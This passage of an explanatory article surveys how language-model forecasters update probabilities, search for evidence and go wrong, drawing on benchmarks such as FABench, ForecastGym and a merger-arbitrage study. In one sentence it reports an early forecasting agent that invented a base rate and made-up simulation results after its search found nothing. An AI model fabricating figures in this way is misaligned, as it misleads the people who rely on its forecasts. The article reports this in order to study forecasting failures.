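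Filbry and colleagues also used questions from ForecastBench to check whether models' forecasts obey the basic rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, most sets of answers broke a rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of sets and Gemma in one of 30. A forecaster that answers each question in a new chat can therefore contradict itself, even if each probability looks reasonable alone.

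Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied longer sequences of evidence. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games against an opponent with a hidden strategy, card or identity, and each move the opponent made was a piece of evidence. The researchers asked the models what they believed about the opponent, and also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal activations.

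The beliefs that the classifiers read from Llama changed by about the right amount in the early rounds, but by too little later. The correlation between these changes and the ones Bayes' rule required fell by more than half, by round 10 in the simplest game and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game. If the changes were half the right size, the threat in the budget example would lower the forecast only to 79%. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, which suggests that Llama gives less weight to evidence from the middle of a long history.

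Updates on real forecasting questions looked even worse. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 tests, and compared how a model's forecast moved with how the Metaculus crowd's forecast had moved. The models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and matched the crowd's direction, counting no change as a direction, in only 22% to 35% of the tests. When asked only whether an article should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving models all the earlier articles as well as the latest did not help.

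These figures exaggerate the problem. The models forecast on a scale from 1 to 10, but even the smallest movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. A model whose estimate moved by two percentage points after an article had to repeat its old answer, which counted as an error. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the article.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the difference comes from whether the models could reason before answering. In the protein game, models that reasoned could start from the original probabilities and multiply in every result so far. Models that answered immediately had to do the same calculation in one pass, from a history that grew longer each time. Sobotka and colleagues also measured beliefs without letting the models reason first, so their results may not apply well to a model that reasons at length before giving a probability.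 Vitali and Banaji's models answered directly too, but evidence with a likelihood of zero requires little calculation.

Tools help when the arithmetic is hard, as Gemini's simulation shows, but neither tools nor reasoning determine how strong a piece of evidence is. The protein game supplied that strength as figures, but a forecaster who reads that a coalition party has threatened to vote against a budget usually has to estimate it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to estimate the strength of testimony in Cheng and colleagues' trials. Without instructions about how to update, their probabilities of guilt correlated only moderately with the ones Bayes' rule gives. Some of the mismatch may come from the benchmark, which used another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, though human raters mostly agreed with those ratings.

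In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues measured how much forecasts depend on a model's judgment of the evidence. They saved the articles that an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, had found for each question, and asked several models to forecast from those articles alone. GLM scored 0.702 on their Brier score, which adds up errors over all the options, so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.649, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623, and a version of GLM that they had trained to forecast scored 0.642. Replacing the articles with those that the trained version had found improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

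Over half of the 0.060 difference between GLM and its trained version was present before either read any evidence. When both saw only the question, the trained version was better by 0.035. That part of its advantage is closer to a better base rate than to better updating.

### Updating a written belief

Murphy built a forecasting agent around repeated updating, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). It works in five steps:

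1. The agent receives the question, the forecast date and, where available, a starting estimate, which is the market price or the past share of Yes outcomes.
2. It writes a *belief state*, which consists of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions it still needs to answer. In the same output it chooses an action, such as a web search.
3. The system carries out the action and, for web searches, removes any result that a second model judges to contain information from after the forecast date.
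4. The agent reads the new material, revises the belief state, and explains why its probability changed.
5. The agent searches and revises again until it submits a forecast, with a limit of ten steps. The system then combines the forecasts from five independent runs.

Despite the name, the agent does not calculate likelihood ratios. It reads the evidence and writes a new probability.

Murphy describes one run on a Metaculus question asking whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. With no starting estimate, the agent began at 50%. After one search it lowered its forecast to 5%, noting that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time. It raised the forecast to 65% on learning that President Trump had signed an executive order for the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. It kept that forecast for seven more steps, then submitted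 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which such sites take years to update. The site did not make the change in time.

In odds form, going from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, which is a lot to infer from what Google did. Part of that move was a change of reference class, because few attempts to rename a place have a presidential order behind them. Going from 65% to 28% implies a ratio of about 1/5, but no new search result prompted it. The agent drew a conclusion from pages it had already seen, so its 65% forecast had not used all of its evidence. The agent missed the point about map images in the other four runs, and the average forecast was 57%.

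### Results on ForecastBench

Murphy tested BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025, half market questions and half dataset questions. The scores are on the Brier Index.

| System | Market | Dataset | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (first round only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Market price or past share, no language model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
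| Foresight-32B (second round only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |

BLF was the only system with a statistically significant overall lead over the baseline without a language model. Its lead over Grok on the round they shared could be due to chance, as could its 2.3-point lead over the market price on market questions. The clearest gain was on dataset questions, but some of that gain did not come from updating, because a simple statistical tool answered the questions from the economic database DBnomics, which made up a fifth of the dataset questions.

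The comparison also favours BLF because Murphy ran it afterwards as a backtest, while the other systems submitted their forecasts at the time, so only BLF could have benefited from leaked information. An audit by another model flagged 1.5% of the search results that the agent saw.

To test the belief state, Murphy ran the same agent without it. Adding the belief state raised the overall score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.4 with GPT-5.4, a difference that could be chance. Most of the gain was on market questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 with a belief state and 78.9 without one. It would have scored higher than 78.9 by copying the market price it was given. The belief state also made the five runs agree more closely in both Gemini models, but not in GPT-5.4. This suggests it stopped Gemini from moving away from a good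 starting estimate without good reason. Murphy could not rule out that it also led to better searches.

In another test, the agent kept only its latest belief state and the latest result, with no memory of earlier steps. On the 92 questions where every run finished, this version scored 75.1, against 72.7 for the agent that kept its whole history. The difference could be chance, but the short summary did at least as well as the full history. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that more articles did not help, and Sobotka and colleagues' finding that updates weaken as a history grows.

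### Calculating the update explicitly

Since BLF only imitates Bayes' rule, Murphy also tried applying the rule itself to the evidence from 80 of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash read each search result and rated, from 0 to 10, how typical that result would be if the event were going to happen and how typical it would be if the event were not. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then used the ratio of the two as the likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 2, for example, give 8.5/2.5, or 3.4.

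The explicit calculation did much worse than the written belief. Its best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for BLF and 63.1 for the starting estimates alone. Asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly did even worse, because the ratios were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction.

Murphy also had to weaken the ratios, because search results often repeat each other and multiplying them counts the same evidence several times. The best version raised each ratio to the power 0.35. In the budget example, that would turn 1/6 into about 0.53 and give a forecast of 83%. When the model rated the full text of the search results instead of short summaries, some versions worked best with a power of 0.05, or even 0, which ignores the evidence. The explicit method still did worse, even though Murphy chose the power that worked best on the same 80 questions, which should have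 favored it.

The multiplication is trivial, so the errors must come from the ratings and from overlap between the search results. A stronger model might rate the evidence better than Gemini 3 Flash did, but if it rated each article separately, it would still need a crude correction for overlap, such as the 0.35. A model that reads all the evidence together can notice that two articles repeat one announcement. For now, the odds form may be more useful for checking a model's forecast than for producing it.

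### Calibration by source

After the agent submits its forecasts, Murphy adjusts them with a formula fitted to past results. The formula multiplies the log odds by one number, which makes all forecasts more or less extreme, and adds another, which moves them all towards Yes or No. It then adds a separate shift for each source, such as Polymarket or DBnomics. The fitting method penalises large shifts, so a source with few questions is less likely to get a big correction by chance.

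If the shift for Polymarket were −0.4, for example, the odds of every Polymarket forecast would fall by a third, and a forecast of 60% would become 50%. The system applies this shift, a kind of base rate for the source, after the agent has weighed the evidence, so the system can count the same information twice. A market price already reflects how rarely such questions resolve Yes, and a forecast that starts from that price may reflect it too.

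The results are consistent with this. In early tests with Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, calibration by source raised the overall score by 1.8 points when the agent didn't have the market price and by 1.0 when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear gain, even though the data used to fit a correction could include the same question with a different deadline, which may have inflated the method's results.

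### BLF on other questions

Ye and colleagues later ran BLF with a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, on two other sets of questions, from March to May 2026. On Forecast-Dojo, it improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.671. On FutureX, the improvement was smaller, from 0.612 to 0.592, and the share of questions the model got right did not rise.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster benefits from keeping its written belief between forecast dates. One version of their trained model carried a notebook forward to each new date, and the other started afresh. The notebook did not help. The model scored 0.630 with it and 0.626 without it on Forecast-Dojo, and 0.545 with it and 0.528 without it on FutureX. They suggest this is because training rewarded each forecast separately and gave the model no credit for notes that would help it later.

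## Searching for decisive evidence, and what happens when it is missed

Forecasters can update only on evidence they have found. Suppose that in the drug example, the FDA moved its target date from April 30 to July 30, and the company mentioned this only in its quarterly results. Approval by April 30 is now very unlikely, but a language model that misses the new date will still answer about 75%, or more if the other news about the drug is good.

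### Where a search can lose a fact

A model that searches for the drug's name and "FDA approval" will mostly get articles about the trial, because no newspaper wrote about the new date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reduces this risk by having a language model write up to four queries for each question. These can cover the rule and source that will settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events occur, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. A search for reasons approval might not come in time is the most likely to find the new date.

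A search service can return only pages that it has indexed. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four commercial services, with some follow-ups, and found that four in five of the web addresses were each returned by only one service. Some facts are in no index, because they exist only in sales trackers or live dashboards. For one new album, every service returned projections of at most 46,000 units in the first week, while a prediction market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album opened with 61,000.

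The search service ranks the pages and returns a short excerpt from each. If the company's quarterly results rank fifteenth and the model requests ten pages, it doesn't receive them. If they rank third, the excerpt may cover only revenue. In FABench, a benchmark that Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, an excerpt has at most 500 characters, about 80 words, and the model has to decide from that whether to open the page. An opened page is returned 20,000 characters at a time, so the model has to make another request to reach a fact near the end of a long filing.

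The model also has to keep the fact until it gives its probability. In ForecastGym, models forecast the same question every two days, and 92–95% of the items they cited came from the newest batch of results. A model could easily lose a fact from an earlier batch unless it had put it in its notes. If the model still has the fact but gives it too little weight, the search succeeded and the error is in how the model interpreted the evidence.

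A search can also fail to find a base rate. In 2024 FutureSearch examined the reasoning of an early forecasting agent whose search had found no relevant data. The agent had made up both a base rate and the results of a simulation.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how errors divide among these steps when AI systems search document collections. In 35.7% of the wrong answers, the system never retrieved the right document. In 23.0% it found the document but not the right page, and in 28.8% it had the right page and still answered wrongly. The strongest models mostly made this last kind of error. The test questions had answers in the documents, whereas a forecaster doesn't know whether a decisive fact exists.

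### Why a missed fact leads to overconfidence

An honestly counted base rate already reflects facts the forecaster hasn't seen. Some of the 515 priority applications had problems that no outsider knew about, which is partly why the first-review approval rate is 78% and not higher.

This protection fails when people ask the question because something has changed. In the coup example, question writers mostly asked about the ten countries with recent unrest, where the risk is 12%. A model whose search misses the unrest will forecast 2%, the average for all 100 countries.

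Forecasters also err when they treat an unsuccessful search as proof that nothing happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the FDA has extended a drug's target date, and that the model's search would find an extension 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of an extension is still (0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. If the search would find an extension 95% of the time, that chance falls to about 1%.

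Partial evidence can also lead a forecaster to put the case in too narrow a class. Imagine 100 announced mergers, of which 84 go through. A thorough search finds bad news about 12 of the 16 that fail and 4 of the 84 that succeed. Of the 84 deals with no bad news found, 80 (95%) go through. A search half as good finds bad news about 6 of the failures and 2 of the successes, which leaves 92 deals with no bad news found, of which 82 (89%) go through. A forecaster who runs the weaker search but uses the 95% rate will be overconfident.

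The Brier score, where lower is better, heavily penalizes overconfidence. A forecast of 0.98 for an event that does not happen scores 0.96, while 0.80 scores 0.64. If the event does happen, 0.98 scores 0.0004 and 0.80 scores 0.04. Moving from 0.80 to 0.98 improves the score by 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not, so one missed fact can cancel the gain from eight good forecasts. The move improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 89%.

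### Eight models with and without search

Wang and colleagues built FABench to measure how much search helps. It has 287 yes-or-no questions in nine domains, including finance, health, sports and weather. All have the same forecast date, July 1, 2026, and their deadlines fall between about two days and six months later. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. Language models wrote 254 questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

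Eight models forecast in four settings: without tools, with an offline archive, with a screened web search, and with both. The archive held about 20 million English-language news pages captured before July 1 and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. For the web search, another model read each page and withheld it if it contained later information or if its timing was unclear. The forecasters could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. They could not open prediction-market sites, so they could not copy the price.

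The scores below are on the Brier Index, and the last two columns are for the setting with both sources.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Web | Both | Gain | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | +4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | +4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | +4.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | +2.4 | 0.8 |
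| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | +5.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | +3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | +2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | +1.5 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model's score in every setting, and access to both sources raised scores by an average of 3.4 points. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, every model without search scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market price. With both sources, six of the eight models came within 3 points of it, and the best three scored slightly higher than the market. The questions remained hard, since the best overall score, 58.4, corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, only 31% below the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

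Models' gains from search correlated weakly with their accuracy without tools (rank correlation ρ = 0.24) and strongly with the number of pages they read (ρ = 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model without tools, but it opened less than one page per question and gained 2.4 points from search. Kimi K3 was second worst without tools, but it read 6.6 pages per question and gained 5.8 points.

Reading more pages may not have caused the larger gains. Eight models are too few for a precise correlation, and a model that reads a lot may also write better queries. Qwen3.8-27B read more pages than GPT-6 Sol but gained little more than half as much. Kimi K3 also had more room to improve. Isolating the effect of reading would require giving the same model different limits on how many pages it can open.

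Gains were much smaller in an earlier run on questions dated March 1. On 232 written questions, search changed three models' scores by between −1.5 and +1.6 points, and on 300 Polymarket questions, the archive added 0.5 to 2.3 points. Those models could make only 20 or 50 tool calls per question, which may explain part of the difference, but the questions and the search system also differed. The 3.4-point gain may not carry over to other sets of questions.

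The gains also depended on the subject. In technology, health and culture, the archive alone added about 1.7 to 3.5 points, and adding the web increased the gain to between 4.0 and 6.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions often ask whether an announced event will happen on schedule, and that the deciding facts are on company and regulator websites that a news archive may lack. The drug's new target date is one such fact. In geopolitics, searching both sources lowered the average score by 0.7 points, perhaps because it returned mostly commentary and competing predictions.

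Models forecast no better with both sources than with the web alone. When a model's three search settings produced different scores on a question, the forecast using both sources was the best of the three 32% of the time and the worst 32% of the time. A third run with the same information would do about as well, so the models do not seem to have identified the better source for each question.

Wang and colleagues also identified the questions on which the models' average Brier score was above 0.25, which is worse than answering 50%. Search brought the average below 0.25 on 41 questions and raised it above 0.25 on 11. On another 76, the average was above 0.25 with or without search, and on 28 of those no model beat a 50% forecast.

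Not all of those 76 questions are failures of search. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 70% to every question would score 0.49 on the 30% of events that did not happen. In other cases the models found relevant pages but misused them, as in three failures that Wang and colleagues traced.

### The Bank of Korea's July meeting

One of the 41 corrected questions asked whether the Bank of Korea would keep its base rate at 2.50% on July 16, 2026. The bank had left the rate unchanged at eight meetings in a row, so Laplace's rule gives a 90% chance of another hold. Without tools, the models gave a hold a probability between 60% and 83%.

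Search turned up a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from the governor, and rising inflation, some of it public for a month. *한은, 기준금리 2.50% 동결* (임, 2026), a Korean news report from May 28, described the governor's first meeting, which ended in a hold, and its headline predicted a later rise. Every model with search gave a hold a probability of at most 0.30, even when it could search only the archive. The board then voted unanimously to raise the rate to 2.75%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea raises policy rate by 25 bps to 2.75 pct* (2026). It was the first rise in three and a half years, and the bank signalled more, according to AsiaOne's *BOK hikes rates for first time in 3-and-a-half years, signals more* (2026).

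A model that lowered its probability of a hold from 0.83 to 0.30 cut its odds from 4.9:1 to 0.43:1. It therefore treated the evidence as about 11 times more probable if the bank was about to change its rate than if it was not. For a model that started at 0.60, the ratio is 3.5. Both ratios are minimums, because some models ended below 0.30.

These ratios are well below the 36 in the imaginary central bank example, so the starting estimate still mattered. A model that started at 90% would have put the probability of a hold at 72% after applying a ratio of 3.5, or 45% after applying a ratio of 11. Either forecast would have given too much weight to the old record.

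The low probability of a hold was reasonable as well as lucky. Xinhua reports that 66 of 100 bond experts polled expected a rise that month. That share is not a probability, but it suggests that the evidence favored a rise without being conclusive. The models also could not have used the June inflation figure of 3.2%, since June had only just ended on the forecast date.

Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a successful search, so it does not show how often search finds such facts. Overall, they found that the models did worse than a 50% forecast on 117 questions without tools, and that search corrected 41 of these (35%).

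### The worst forecasts of merger deals

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) investigated where a forecaster's largest errors came from. In merger arbitrage, investors buy shares in a company after another company has agreed or offered to buy it. They earn the difference between the share price and the offer if the deal closes, and usually lose money if it collapses. The share price therefore implies a probability that the deal will close. If shares traded at $40 before a $50 offer and now trade at $48, that probability is about (48 − 40)/(50 − 40), or 80%.

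The study covers 1,648 large deals from 2022 to 2025, of which 84% closed as announced. Twelve research agents prepare a file on each deal from company filings, shareholder records, expert commentary and a database of past mergers, but not the open web. A version of GPT-4o then reads the file, typically about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and gives the probabilities that the deal will close, attract a higher bid or fail. Its instructions are to start from historical completion rates and then weigh the good and bad signs in the deal.

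Jajal and colleagues trained this model on 1,244 earlier deals. For each deal, another model with access to the outcome wrote an example report. That model could use only facts available on the forecast date, but it chose which to emphasise based on the outcome.

They tested the system on 404 later deals in 42 countries, using a version of the Brier score in which failed deals count as much in total as successful ones. The trained system scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for calibrated share prices, 0.201 for GPT-4o without the training and 0.214 for GPT-5.1. This measure suits investors, who lose most when deals fail, but it penalizes forecasts that stick to the base rate. Always answering 86%, roughly the share of deals that ended well for the target's shareholders, would score about 0.12 on the ordinary Brier score and 0.38 on this one.

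The tests also compared how much past deals and facts about the current deal improved the forecasts. With only a summary of the deal's terms, the system scored 0.172 (lower is better). Adding the agent that looks up similar past mergers did not improve the score (0.175), while adding the agent that studies who owns the shares improved it to 0.158. Removing the past-mergers agent from the full system worsened the score from 0.151 to 0.161, though that difference could be due to chance.

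The team then had GPT-5 assign a main cause to each of the system's 100 largest errors. It attributed 60 to missing, outdated or wrong context, and 20 to signals that the forecasting model had but under-weighted. It attributed another 17 to miscalibration, where the model identified the right risks but gave the wrong probability, and the last 3 to shocks that nobody could have foreseen. It attributed none to invented facts.

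| Forecast of a good outcome | What happened | What the model did not know | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Failed | The offer's terms, including that holders of two-thirds of the shares had to accept | 0.96 |
| 0.81 | Failed | One shareholder held over 30% of the shares and could block the deal | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | Failed | The target's board had publicly rejected the proposal | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | Completed | The current offer, since the file described a bid that had lapsed in 2019 | 0.64 |
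| 0.07 | Completed | The companies had formally announced the merger that day | 0.86 |

These facts were public on the forecast date. In each case the model's reasoning made sense given the information it had, so someone who read only the rationale would have had little reason to doubt it.

The 60 is a rough figure. GPT-5 knew how each deal had ended, which makes it easy to find some fact that pointed to the outcome. It attributed only 3 errors to unforeseeable events, which seems low, because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten without having missed anything. Some of the research agents also ran on GPT-5, so it may have been judging its own omissions. Jajal and colleagues describe no human check of the labels. A simple test would be to have GPT-5 look for missing facts in the 100 best forecasts too. If it found them in half of those, the 60 would be much weaker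 evidence that missing facts caused the errors.

The errors may also come from fewer than 100 deals, because the system forecast each deal on nearly three dates on average and could have missed the same fact each time.

### How much error comes from missing evidence

ForecastGym offers a better-controlled comparison. Every two days, Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After the questions resolved, they gave the recorded results to different models. Without evidence, four models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than always answering 50%. With results from one service, Tavily, their last forecasts scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176.

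In each of the 111 cases where the models did much worse than the market, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast, then checked whether the models had seen it or another search service had returned it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap with the market to public information the models never saw as to misreading. Gemini had access to the outcomes, but the recorded search results make it easier to verify whether a fact was available. In a separate test without a judge, switching the search service changed Gemini's own Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models.

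Other studies attribute more of the failures to how models use what they find. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined agents that answer difficult questions by searching, and attributed only 22.8% of their failures to never retrieving the decisive evidence. In 25.0% of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Ye and colleagues similarly found that replacing a model's articles with better ones improved forecasts less than replacing the model did.

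Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much the systems could search. In *SearchAuditor*, agents that made few tool calls missed the decisive evidence in 29% to 33% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for agents that made many. Agents that made many calls failed more often at choosing between the candidate answers they had found or at checking them against all the conditions in the question. The merger system could not search the web, and ForecastGym's models read results from queries they had not written, so both were more likely to miss evidence than an agent that can keep searching.

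### How leaks inflate the value of search

To measure what search adds, researchers usually run a backtest with and without it. Any later information that leaks into the search results helps only the forecasts made with search, so it looks like a benefit of searching. On FABench, the eight models averaged 53.0 without tools. If search had revealed the answers to 10% of the questions and had no other effect, the average would have risen to about 55.4. A small leak could therefore have produced most of the 3.4-point gain seen with search.

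Date filters do not prevent such leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. The results directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55% of the questions, respectively. Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 when based on leak-free pages and 0.10 when based on badly leaking ones. This is a rise from 51 to 68 on the Brier Index, five times the average gain on FABench.

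Leaks happen because web pages change. A preview of a football match can become a report of the result at the same address and keep its old date. An old article can also have links to newer stories beside it. Tao and colleagues repeated their queries after 60 questions had settled, this time using the services' date filters. Results from one service, Exa, made the outcome almost explicit for 92% of the questions, and those from Tavily did so for 60%. Exa's filter removed pages with a later date but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Gemini scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results and 0.137 with Tavily's, but 0.224 with the results Tavily had returned when the questions were open.

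Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and got prominent pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster searching in 2018 would probably have found the same pages much further down the list. A backtest that uses today's rankings can therefore hide the retrieval gap it is supposed to measure.

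FABench handles leakage fairly well. Its archive alone produced about four-fifths of the gain, even though it cannot contain later pages and does not use a commercial search engine's rankings. The model that screened web pages withheld 16.0% of about 300,000 and was not given the questions or answers. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again more carefully, it found only 14 leaking pages that it had let through the first time. However, the models that wrote some of the questions had access to the outcomes, which may have affected what they asked.

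Strict controls against leaks tend to make backtests understate what search can do, whereas leaks tend to make them overstate it. Screening also removes legitimate pages whose timing is unclear, and Jajal and colleagues, who turned off web search completely to avoid leaks, acknowledge that this left facts out of their model's files. Tao and colleagues avoided most of both problems by recording search results while questions were open, but this method requires waiting for the outcomes.

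### Checking for a gap before trusting a forecast

Even when a model's rationale sounds convincing, a reader can often spot gaps in its search record by listing the facts that would reverse the forecast and checking whether the model looked for each one. For the drug, these facts include a new target date, a failed factory inspection and a rejection letter. If the model never searched for a change of date, it assumed there was none when it forecast 75%.

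The merger system had an agent for this job, which read the other agents' work and looked for missing information. Removing it worsened the score from 0.151 to 0.164, one of the larger losses from removing a single agent, though this too could be due to chance. For each test deal, GPT-5 wrote a checklist of the less obvious risks and reassuring facts that an analyst could have found within about a week of the announcement. The trained model's reports covered 50.2% of the items, compared with 21.5% for the untrained model's, but still missed about half.

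Source dates are another clue. If the newest page about the drug is from January and the forecast date is April 10, the model lacks current information. The merger forecast that relied on a 2019 bid would have failed this check.

When a search finds nothing, the reader can test whether it would have found an extension if there had been one. The FDA has extended the target dates of other drugs, so the reader can run the same search for ten of those extensions. If it finds six, that supports the 60% detection rate in the earlier example, and an unsuccessful search for this drug leaves a 9% chance of an extension.

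Running the model several times is less useful for finding missed evidence, because all the runs may use the same search service and miss the same page. Their agreement shows that the forecast is stable, but the evidence may still be incomplete. Different services return mostly different pages, so a run with a second service is a better test.

A large disagreement with a market price is also a reason to search again. Tao and colleagues simulated trades in which models bet against the market whenever their forecast differed from the price by more than five points. When the models sold at the next forecast, normally two days later, they lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move further away from the forecasts. The traders often seemed to have information that the models lacked.

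If the search may still have missed something after these checks, the forecaster can adjust the probability to allow for it. Suppose the evidence supports 98%, but there is a 15% chance that the search missed something important, in which case the probability would be 50%. The forecast should then be 0.85 × 98 + 0.15 × 50, or about 91%. If the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.83 instead of 0.96. If it does happen, forecasting 91% instead of 98% worsens the score by less than 0.01.

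## When evidence is found but misread

In some of the worst merger forecasts, the forecaster found the right evidence but misread it. Wang and colleagues looked for such errors by reading the full research records for eight FABench questions, and they describe one example of each kind of failure. The examples show how misreading happens but not how often. The records come from an earlier run than the one that produced the probabilities below.

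### An unofficial launch window

One question asked whether ISRO, India's space agency, would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight for India's first human spaceflight programme, by September 15, 2026. All eight models gave a launch a probability of 0.40 or less when they had only the news archive, but four of them gave between 0.50 and 0.75 when they had only web search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a ground station time window relayed on social media. They gave it more weight than a newer statement from the programme's head, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. ISRO did not launch G1 by the deadline.

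These models in effect put G1 in the class of launches with a specific window, which usually fly close to that window. The flight's own earlier target dates were a better class. According to Business Today's *Gaganyaan's first test flight is set for December* (2026), G1 was also due in December 2024 and December 2025. It missed both targets, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of meeting the next one. The question's deadline fell more than three months before that next target, so a sensible starting point was even lower, perhaps 10%.

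A careful forecaster would then have asked how often such windows appear before launches that slip. If they appear before 80% of launches that go ahead and 40% of those that slip, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability rises from 10% to 18%.

All of this was available by the forecast date, July 1. The Wire's *ISRO's Gaganyaan mission could face potential delays due to ongoing safety assessments* reported that on June 27 ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, spoke of a launch by the end of 2026 and a possible delay to the third quarter of 2027. According to Open Magazine's *Gaganyaan mission* (2026), work on the spacecraft was still under way in late November.

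When the models could search both the archive and the web, only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30. The dates on the archive's news stories may have made it easier to see which statement was the latest. But search does not typically mislead in this way, since 7 of the 11 questions on which it misled the models were about finance.

Karkar and Chopra (2025) found similar errors in older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, they asked four models 150 questions with and without ten news excerpts. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered No with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it switched to Yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not reach that level. A possible rise reported in a headline must go through several official steps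 before it happens.

Another of their examples is less convincing. A model gave the S&P 500 share index a 34% chance of standing above 6,050 on June 13, then 54% after reading that it was "flirting with 6000". The index finished below 6,050, but one outcome is weak evidence that 54% was too high. A rough calculation is more useful. If the index stood at 6,000 with three trading days left, and a typical daily move was 1%, the chance of ending above 6,050 was about 32%. The current price already reflected everything in the news excerpts.

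All four models got more finance questions right with the news excerpts, but three of the four got fewer right on entertainment and on technology. With 25 questions per subject, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### A consensus that was wrong

Another FABench question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would beat its predecessor's opening-weekend gross of $56.6 million. The models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99, with or without search. The film took $43.1 million on its opening weekend, less than every published forecast.

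Search could not correct this error because it returned the consensus itself, which was well above the threshold. Some models also found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. The implicit reference class was films that the industry expects to clear a threshold easily. That class is reasonable, but the models' forecasts don't seem to account for how often such films fall short.

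The chance of passing $56.6 million depends on how far opening weekends usually land from the forecasts. If the consensus was $75 million and forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 99% when the standard deviation is 10% of the consensus, 89% when it is 20%, and 79% when it is 30%. The number of forecasters who agree matters much less, because they mostly work from the same ticket pre-sales and audience surveys.

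A forecaster could not have known on July 1 that the film would take $43.1 million, but could have checked how accurate past forecasts had been and how often remakes open above the originals. Someone who did this and answered 0.79 would still have scored badly (0.62) without having made a mistake. An answer of 0.99 scored worse (0.98), and was justified only if such forecasts almost never miss by a quarter.

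### The wrong coin

The third question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. Search lowered every model's probability, and with both sources no model went above 0.35. The models correctly found that a gold coin with Trump's portrait would take months to produce, but they applied that timeline to every Trump coin and missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on an unannounced fast track.

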